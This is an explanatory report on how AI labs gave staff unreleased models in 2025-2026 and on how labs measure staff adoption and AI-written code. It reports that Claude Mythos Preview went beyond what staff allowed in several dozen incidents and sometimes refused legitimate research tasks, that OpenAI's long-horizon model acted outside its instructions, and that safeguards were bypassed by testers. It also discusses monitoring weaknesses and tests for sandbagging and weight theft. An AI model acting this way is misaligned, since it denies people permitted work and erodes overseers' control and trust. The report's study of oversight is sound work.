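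OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, and thezvi praised it for that. For self-improvement, OpenAI was confident enough to rule out High based on two tests, while telling the public that the model had powerfully accelerated its research.

### Who had the early versions, and when

OpenAI has not said when its staff first used GPT-5.3-Codex. The remark about jobs changing within two months suggests early December 2025, but the GPT-5.2 models may explain that change equally well. The outside specialists who attacked OpenAI's new cyber safeguards used GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.2-Codex in January, which is weak evidence that the new model was not ready to share for most of that time. Staff most likely had the model some weeks before the public, with the researchers on the training run using it earlier than the alpha testers.

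The launch post mentions the research and engineering teams, one further researcher and a data scientist among these people, but gives no total and does not say whether the alpha testers were all employees. Apollo and Irregular had near-final versions, and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies had early access. The British testers took about ten hours to find a way around the safeguards on forbidden cyber requests. Customers with paid ChatGPT plans got the model on launch day, but OpenAI held back API access until it could offer that safely.

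Most of the safeguards in the card are for customers. For instance, OpenAI could send a suspicious request to a weaker model and require heavy users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. The card does not say whether any of these safeguards applied to staff, and it does not describe a test that early versions had to pass before employees could use them.

OpenAI began monitoring its internally deployed models around September 2025, and by February 2026 the system covered all internal use of Codex through standard harnesses. The monitoring examined what an agent had done after the fact. OpenAI conceded that it could not prevent harm and would not be adequate as a formal safeguard against the risks of internal deployment. The company thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. OpenAI disclosed more here than it had about staff use of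 the first Codex, and it is unusual for a company to list the weaknesses of its own controls so plainly.

In the card, OpenAI also said it had recently noticed that its Preparedness Framework could be read as requiring safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. It said it had meant this to apply only when the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and promised to clarify the text. Under the narrower rule, OpenAI did not have to show that its safeguards for staff use of GPT-5.3-Codex were sufficient. But it admitted in the same passage that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, on which GPT-5.3-Codex had just improved by 13 points.

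## Unreleased models in staff hands in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Code had been public for exactly a year, so this time staff had early access only to the model, which most customers never got. By about May, OpenAI was also running an unreleased model internally, one designed to work alone for very long periods. At some point it temporarily withdrew that model from its staff. Both companies later published accounts of these events.

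### A day of tests before staff access

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new model as soon as it judged a snapshot ready, based on tests during training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model had very strong general abilities, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's internal systems. Anthropic therefore added 24 hours of alignment testing, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before staff could use the model in agentic tools such as Claude Code.

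During those 24 hours only a small testing group had the model. People from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. They ran automated audits of its behaviour, checked whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and had security specialists try to get it to steal model weights. They also ran it on a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, which was unusually relevant because staff were about to give the model the same kind of work.

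The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning the model did not appear to be pursuing aims of its own. They recommended going ahead, and Anthropic's research leadership reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

Anthropic later criticised the exercise as a "coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks and said it had not tested the model hard enough in the long working sessions that worried the company most. The one-day limit had focused attention on the most blatant failures, and a small group could not reproduce the variety of work the whole company would do with the model. Anthropic also wished it had rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot. The most concerning behaviour was discovered only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

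This assessment is believable because it reflects badly on the company. It also suggests that a longer check would have solved only part of the problem, since a week of testing by the same small group would have eased the time pressure but added little variety. Staff would still have done some of the testing. Anthropic nevertheless considered the check worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, called the check an important detail that readers had overlooked.

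### Six weeks of staff use

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, best describes what staff did with the model. People in research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards used it, heavily for coding and generating data. Sometimes they worked closely with it, and sometimes they let it work as an autonomous agent. It could use computing resources but had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic judged it highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days.

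Several of these uses are privileged tasks, as Charnock and colleagues define the term. Anthropic did not say how many employees had Mythos Preview or how much of the company's work it did, but it did say that staff gave the model more autonomy than any earlier one. Staff found that it completed harder tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, and did so more reliably. They complained that early versions wrote dense, jargon-filled prose and sometimes refused legitimate research tasks.

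The model went beyond what staff had asked for or allowed in a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. Anthropic responded by changing the model's training at several points, and it does not mention pausing staff use. It admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff, and wrote that a surprise of this kind "sets a concerning precedent".

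Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It explained that people give a more capable model harder work and wider permissions, and supervise it less. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice by leading them up harder climbs.

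The argument is sound, but it implies that the risk depends on how staff use the model as well as on the model itself, and outsiders have only a broad description of that use. On 10 April Anthropic revised the report to limit its hopeful remarks about future models to problems similar to those it had found in Mythos Preview.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after staff got it. Before the announcement, it shared early versions with a few external pilot users and gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the launch partners had access well before the announcement, citing Anthropic's statement that the model went first to staff and then to a small set of customers. Anthropic gave no date for the customers' access, so the staff's lead over the first partners was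 shorter than six weeks by an unknown amount.

Anthropic's public risk assessment lagged behind staff use. Its February 2026 risk report made claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, as METR noted in its review. Anthropic gave employees a stronger model, Mythos Preview, that same month and published its analysis of the model with the announcement in April.

### Why most customers did not get it

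Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its cybersecurity abilities. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers can use this ability to break into systems, just as defenders can use it to fix flaws. Anthropic therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain important software through a scheme called Project Glasswing, whose terms limited them to using it for cybersecurity work.

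Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. The company could therefore decide differently for a later model.

Withholding the model from the public reduced the danger of misuse by attackers, but not the danger of the model acting against its instructions inside Anthropic. The company treated the two dangers separately. Because so few outsiders had the model, the risk report left out harm from external use and covered only what the model might do inside the company. It examined six possibilities, including the threats that Charnock and colleagues raise, and is one of the few published risk assessments devoted to internal use.

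Ordinary customers had to wait for Mythos Preview's successor, which Anthropic released in June, more than three months after its staff got the original. Anthropic (2026) describes the successor as one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company offered Fable 5 for general use with added safeguards and kept Mythos 5 for trusted partners.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

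OpenAI disclosed its own episode on 20 July 2026 in a post on its website, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The model had no public name. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

OpenAI also evaluated it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to adjust the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model. Six later record entries cite its work. This was very small-scale AI research, but it is better evidence of research ability than OpenAI offered for GPT-5.3-Codex, because outsiders used the result.

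OpenAI described staff use of the model as limited and monitored, but gave no start date, number of users or list of teams. During this period the model sometimes acted outside its instructions, in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI then paused internal access.

During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to keep following instructions over long sessions. It also added monitoring and gave employees a clearer view of what the model was doing and more control over it. Before restoring access, the company tried the new safeguards on a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that they caught considerably more misbehavior than before and that it judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

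OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the share that the safeguards caught. It also acknowledged that the model does not always behave the same way when staff rerun a situation. The test is therefore decent evidence that the safeguards helped, but it doesn't show how much.

The post gives few dates. OpenAI wrote that it had begun restoring access "several weeks ago" and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. If several weeks means at least three, staff had begun getting the model back by the end of June. The pause must have started earlier, because OpenAI first had to retrain the model and build and test the safeguards. The first incidents therefore probably happened more than a month before OpenAI disclosed them. The gap could have been much longer, since OpenAI has not said whether the incidents came before or after it announced the mathematical result in May.

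The order of publication favoured OpenAI. The public heard about the model's success first and about its misbehaviour two months later, once OpenAI could also report a remedy. There may be good reasons to fix a problem before describing it in public, especially a security problem, but until then outsiders knew only about the success.

OpenAI presented the episode as an argument for iterative deployment, in which a company gives a model to a few users, watches it and widens access as it learns. It argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and Anthropic's retrospective on its 24-hour check supports this. But the approach tests models on the company's own systems, and it works only if the harm stays small enough to undo. Harm from a company's agents can also reach outsiders, as it did in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although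 that happened during an evaluation and not in staff use.

### How the two decisions compare

| | Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI's long-horizon model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of staff access | 24 February 2026 | Undated |
| Checks before access | 24 hours of alignment tests by a small group | Existing evaluations, in which the later problems had not shown up |
| Extent of access | Wide | Limited |
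| Response to incidents | Changes to training | Pause, new safeguards, then limited access again |
| Who decided | Research leadership approved staff access | Not stated |
| First public account | 7 April 2026 | 20 July 2026 |

OpenAI was more cautious about how many people could use the model, which made the pause easier. Withdrawing a model from a small group interrupts little work, while Anthropic would have had to take Mythos Preview away from much of its technical staff. But wide use shows a company more of a model's behaviour sooner. Anthropic also documented its check more carefully. It described who tested the model, for how long and who reviewed the results, whereas OpenAI did not say which evaluations it had run before staff got access or what result would have led it to withhold that access.

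Both companies made their changes in response to incidents, and neither described a rule that would have triggered a pause automatically. They were therefore free to judge how serious each incident was. Both had a strong interest in continuing to use a helpful model, though OpenAI did pause its use.

Outsiders could verify parts of Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview but almost nothing about how staff used it. External groups tested the model's cyber abilities before the announcement. Anthropic also promised some outside reviewers the unredacted risk report and asked them to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate. Anthropic is the only source for the incidents, the number of users and the result of the 24-hour check. For OpenAI's model, outsiders can check the mathematics and the speedrun entries, but only OpenAI knows when it paused access and why it judged the model safe to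 bring back.

METR's pilot exercise with the companies' internal models came closest to filling this gap at Anthropic, because it continued for three weeks after staff got Mythos Preview. METR wrote that the companies had made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those noted in its report. OpenAI's incidents probably happened later in the spring, after the exercise had ended.

### Models with no planned release

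Anthropic described two further internal models in its August 2026 report, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. One was roughly comparable to Mythos 5, and the company expected little use of it even among staff. The other was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been over Opus 4.6, and Anthropic intended to use it only internally.

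Companies usually publish their safety tests when they launch a model, and a model like this never launches. The public therefore learns that it exists mainly through Anthropic's regular risk reports. The reports worked better in this case than in February, because Anthropic disclosed the models while only staff were using them.

Unreleased models also affect how fast AI appears to be improving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises a study of AI development at Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR estimated that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

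He also explains that unreleased models matter to such estimates because someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Adding the recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but it shows that the public record can lag behind what a company knows about its own progress.

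Anthropic redacted much of METR's study, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others speed up, which would make the risks worse. That is a reasonable concern, but it means readers must trust METR on some of the points that matter most.

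### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Evaluators with such access could watch staff use a model before its release.

Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first partner. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, would lead work on testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would follow models through training, observe deployment decisions and speak directly to employees. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

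Accenture's independence is open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

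Anthropic's arrangement with METR came closer to what the letter asked for. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, on 15 October the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. Their access was broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

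UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. It also describes three levels of access, with only METR at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI moved more slowly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including one that gave it time to fix problems before publication. A week later, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent assessment.

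In October a dispute began over how freely OpenAI's staff could talk to outsiders. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, describes OpenAI's dismissal of three employees. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The public statements are not enough to settle the matter. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the formal terms.

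OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

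ITPro also reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, and that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". ITPro does not say how many of the incidents involved staff use.

The terms fell short of Altman's promise. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves assessment team members and chooses which employees they can speak to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

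Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

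The scheme still gives outside assessors much more time on site. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, whereas the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days there in all. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge.

Apollo's work bears most directly on staff use, because one of the four claims it will test is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Its published report will cover internal deployment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

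Whether the claim holds will depend largely on how Apollo defines subversion. OpenAI has disclosed that its long-horizon model acted outside its instructions during internal use. Those incidents would already make the claim false under a broad definition, but a definition limited to models that covertly work against their developer could exclude them.

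## What the adoption and code figures measure

Most of what outsiders know about how heavily staff use these agents comes from a handful of percentages. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more of them since late 2025. Each is a fraction, and the companies often leave out the bottom half of it. Nearly all of them belong to one of four kinds:

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | What it can show | What it cannot show |
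|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who use the tool | People who used it at least once in a period | All staff, or all engineers, in that period | How far the tool has spread | How much each person used it, or whether it helped |
| Code share | Lines attributed to the agent | All lines in a stated body of code | Who typed the code | Whether more or better software came out |
| Pull requests per engineer | Pull requests merged in a period | Engineers employed in that period | The volume of finished changes | Their size and value, or why the number rose |
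| Time saved | Time a task would have taken without the tool, minus the time it took with it | The time without the tool | The effect on a person's work | Anything certain, unless someone also measured the time without the tool |

### Share of staff who use the tool

According to Nicholson, Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, said in December 2025 that Codex adoption among the company's technical staff was above 92 percent. He did not define technical staff or say how recently someone had to have used Codex to count.

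OpenAI's economists were more careful the next summer, saying in an event replay (OpenAI, 2026) that more than 95 percent of all employees, including the legal and HR teams, had used Codex in the past month. In the same data, which ended in June, only about one in five or six people with an account from an outside employer used Codex in a given month, and under 1 percent of people with individual accounts did.

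The figure for all staff has a clear period and a clear denominator, but it counts someone who asked Codex one question in May the same as someone who worked in it all day. It is also close to its maximum, so it can show little about later changes. The economists gave one better measure of intensity. In a given week, about 10 percent of OpenAI's users had more than ten agents running at once at some point.

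They attributed the gap between OpenAI and its customers partly to enthusiasts who promoted the tool within their teams and to leaders who encouraged staff to experiment. High adoption at OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence of usefulness than the same rate would be at a company with no stake in the product. The same applies to the fast adoption of Claude Code at Anthropic.

### Share of code the tool writes

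In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at the company, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams".

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the answer depends on which code one counts. It estimates that AI was writing around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but only about 50 percent across the company. Counting every useful script that someone ran once and threw away would bring the company-wide share closer to 90 percent. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, which rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, but the argument about definitions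 does not depend on the exact numbers.

An Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune a company-wide range of 70 to 90 percent in January 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave the most precise figure, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of merged code as of May 2026. A footnote defines this as the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Executives' estimates of 90 percent or more also include scripts and experimental code.

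According to the footnote, the lower figure is conservative because Anthropic's system for attributing lines misses some of Claude's work, and because the lines it does not attribute to Claude include code that conventional software generated automatically. If Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, conventional software 10 and people 8, Claude's share would be 82 percent of all lines but 91 percent of the lines that people or Claude wrote.

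Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Fortune gives Anthropic's range alongside two other figures. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30 percent in April 2025, nine months before Anthropic's, and a study in *Science* found that AI had written about 29 percent of Python functions by American programmers on GitHub. The *Science* study counted functions in public code, while Anthropic counts merged lines in its own code.

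A high code share does not imply a proportional gain in output. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day. If she still merges 100 and Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80 percent but she produces no more code than before, though she may have more free time. If she still writes 100 lines herself and Claude adds 400, the share is also 80 percent, but she merges five times as much code.

Anthropic's own data are nearer to the second case. The typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that code, the remaining fifth would be about 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct Claude and review its work are unlikely to be typing more than they used to, so much of the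 remainder is probably automatically generated code or work by Claude that the attribution system missed, as the footnote suggests.

Redwood Research expected that even if AI really wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. A reader objected that engineers at a good company are responsible for the quality of the code they merge, and said he would be surprised by a gain of less than four times. They disagreed about the value of the extra code, which line counts don't measure. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than their own in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026.

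Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It estimates the share of AI research and development work that Claude does at each level of a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

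Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack and other internal work records.

The index covers research as well as code, so it improves on counting lines. But work has no natural unit, and the result could change a lot depending on whether one counts tasks, hours or importance. "Leads" is also easy to misread, because a person still sets and supervises the task. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The change between February and August is probably more informative than the level in either month, provided that the rating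 method stayed the same.

### Pull requests per engineer

Counting merged pull requests avoids some of the problems with counting lines, since a person or an automated system has approved each change. The count can still rise for reasons that have little to do with productivity, such as an engineer splitting a large change into ten small ones or an agent producing many small fixes that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of API errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes cut those errors by a factor of a thousand, but in a count of changes each one counts the same as a new feature.

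Whether a figure is per engineer or company-wide causes more confusion. Suppose a company has 100 engineers who each merge 10 pull requests a month, for a total of 1,000. If headcount doubles and pull requests per engineer rise by 70 percent, to 17, the total rises by 240 percent, to 3,400. A journalist could accurately report either 70 percent or 240 percent, and readers who did not know which measure it was would get very different impressions of the tool.

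Sources disagree about what two of Anthropic's figures measure. In his February 2026 interview, Boris Cherny mentioned rises of 70 and 150 percent and a doubling of the team. Stellar Moments reports both percentages as growth per engineer. ZenML's *Building Claude Code*, a summary of the same interview, reports 70 percent as growth per engineer and 150 percent as growth in total output.

ZenML's three numbers are inconsistent if they cover the same period. If total output rose to 2.5 times its old level while the number of engineers doubled, output per engineer would have risen by only 25 percent, not 70. If the 70 and 150 percent increases are both per engineer, as Stellar Moments reports, they must cover different periods.

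The most likely explanation is that the 70 percent figure is older. In December 2025 Anthropic reported a 67 percent increase in merged pull requests per engineer per day when it adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation. If so, the 150 percent would be the growth per engineer from the launch to February 2026, a further rise of about half after the earlier measurement. That fits Anthropic's later report that lines per engineer began climbing more steeply in 2026. This reconstruction depends on dates that neither summary gives, so the two percentages can't reliably be combined or treated as a trend.

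Even a well-measured per-engineer figure does not isolate the effect of the tool. Anthropic's 67 percent figure comes from comparing the same organisation before and after it adopted Claude Code. Over that period the models improved, the company hired new people, and engineers may have changed how they divided up their work.

Huet said that OpenAI engineers using Codex shipped about 70 percent more merged pull requests, but Nicholson's summary does not give the comparison group. If he was comparing them with colleagues who did not use it, that group was small and unusual, since more than 92 percent of technical staff had adopted Codex. It may have included managers, people on leave and researchers who rarely merge anything. Engineers who merge a lot of code also have more chances to use a coding agent.

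Any comparison between people who chose a tool and people who did not is subject to selection bias, because the two groups may have differed before the tool was available. Suppose that 92 of 100 engineers use Codex and merge 17 pull requests a month each, while the other eight merge 10. The users merge 70 percent more, but if they were already merging 14 a month before they had Codex, it raised their output by only about 21 percent, and the rest of the gap existed before they started using it. The bias can also go the other way, if the best engineers see no need for the tool.

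### Time saved

Time saved is closest to what people want to know, but it is the hardest of the four to measure. Nobody can observe how long a task would have taken the same person without the tool, so companies usually ask their staff to guess.

The most detailed example is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), an internal study published on 2 December. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. They recalled figures of 28 percent and 20 percent for a year earlier.

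Someone who becomes 50 percent more productive needs a third less time for each task, not half. Respondents reported spending only slightly less time on each category of work and producing considerably more. Some spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or understand code they had not written. Respondents also estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work, including useful but optional jobs such as dashboards, would not have been done otherwise, so it added to output without saving time.

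Anthropic reports that it recruited 68 survey respondents through posts in Slack channels. It also messaged 207 people on 20 teams directly, and 64 of them, or 31 percent, replied. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to answer. The answers were not anonymous, and the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins with a field for the respondent's name. Respondents also had some reason to rate Claude favorably, since their employer sells it.

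Respondents chose the share of their work that involved AI from bands 20 points wide. If the researchers turned each band into its midpoint, someone who had used no AI would have counted as 10 percent, so the average of 28 percent for a year earlier may be too high. That average also depends on people remembering their habits from a year before.

The survey is better evidence of how staff worked than of how much they gained. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of their work. They kept design decisions for themselves and gave Claude tasks that were easy to check. The transcripts, which do not depend on memory, also point to increasing delegation. Between February and August 2025, the average longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

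In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about their output on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI models. Anthropic found the estimate plausible but said the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

Other surveys at the company had given much weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its results were of little use for judging the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, which matters with only 16 respondents. METR agreed with the report's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but based on other evidence.

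### Tests with a comparison group

METR's doubts about self-reports come partly from its own experiment, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

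The study solves the selection problem by having the same developers do tasks with AI allowed and tasks without, assigned at random. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took them 19 percent longer.

The plausible range is wide, from 2 to 39 percent longer, and the 16 developers knew their projects very well, so they are not typical programmers. The more lasting result is the gap of about 39 points between what the developers believed and what happened. They did not notice the slowdown despite having every chance to, so other people's confidence that a tool is saving them time deserves some suspicion too.

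Anthropic responded to the trial in its own study, noting that the conditions METR associated with the slowdown, such as large, complex codebases and unwritten knowledge, closely matched the tasks its staff said they did not give to Claude. Staff may therefore have learned to choose the right tasks. But the developers in the trial could also choose not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed, and they still lost time. Learning when to use the tool may take longer than the trial lasted.

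METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it reported that developers from the first trial were about 18 percent faster with AI, while new recruits were about 4 percent faster. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect.

METR considered these results unreliable and thought the real speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to join, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and its method of measuring time did not work for developers who ran several agents at once. Widespread AI use now makes a fair trial hard to run, and an adoption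 rate of 92 percent likewise leaves OpenAI with few non-users to compare its users to.

Individual developers can become more productive without customers benefiting. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), by Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work, compared teams with high and low AI use among more than 10,000 developers. Developers on high-use teams merged 98 percent more pull requests but completed only 21 percent more tasks, and their reviews took 91 percent longer. Across whole companies, Faros found no significant link between AI use and better results. This comparison also has the selection problem, since teams were not randomly assigned to high or low AI use.

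Anthropic also reports that human code review became a bottleneck once engineers were merging more code, and that staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

The best test of whether the extra work matters to an AI company is whether its models improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's were improving at about twice the earlier pace, a figure that does not depend on counting code. thezvi reports that METR thought AI's own work on research and development was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

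METR cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 are smaller the more directly they measure model improvement. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code, research staff believed they produced four times as much, and the models improved perhaps twice as fast. The three figures cover different months and groups of people, so their ratios aren't meaningful, but this order is what one would expect if much of the extra code has little effect on the next model.

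### The months before launch

None of these measurements was public while only staff could use Claude Code or Codex. The figures published since then provide some evidence about that period, and those on Claude Code mostly support modest conclusions.

Adoption at Anthropic was probably fast, since both the first-week percentages and the accounts of the usage chart indicate it. But Claude's share of the company's code was small. Anthropic states that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before Claude Code's public launch in February 2025. This fits Cherny's recollection that the tool wrote about 10 percent of his own code. If half the engineers used it and it wrote a tenth of what they merged, the company-wide share would be 5 percent, or less if many of the first week's users had since stopped. The attribution system may have missed some early work, but probably not enough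 for the true share to have been large.

The same document reports that lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. So the surge in adoption in November 2024 did not visibly raise output that year. The 67 percent rise in pull requests probably came mostly after 2024, although Anthropic does not date it. Staff may still have saved time on tasks that produce little code, such as running commands.

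Survey respondents recalled already using Claude in about a quarter of their work in August 2024, a month before Cherny wrote the prototype, so Claude Code cannot account for all of the later gains. Transcripts from February 2025, a month that fell mostly before the launch, suggest that only 14 percent of staff use of the tool involved building new features and 1 percent involved designing or planning code. By August 2025 those shares had reached 37 and 10 percent.

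How much time the early tool saved remains unknown. METR's first trial means that staff enthusiasm, including the launch announcement's claim that the tool was "indispensable", is poor evidence of time saved. The trial does not show that Claude Code slowed anyone down, because it used a different harness and projects outside Anthropic, though its Claude models were of the same generation that Anthropic's staff had before the launch.

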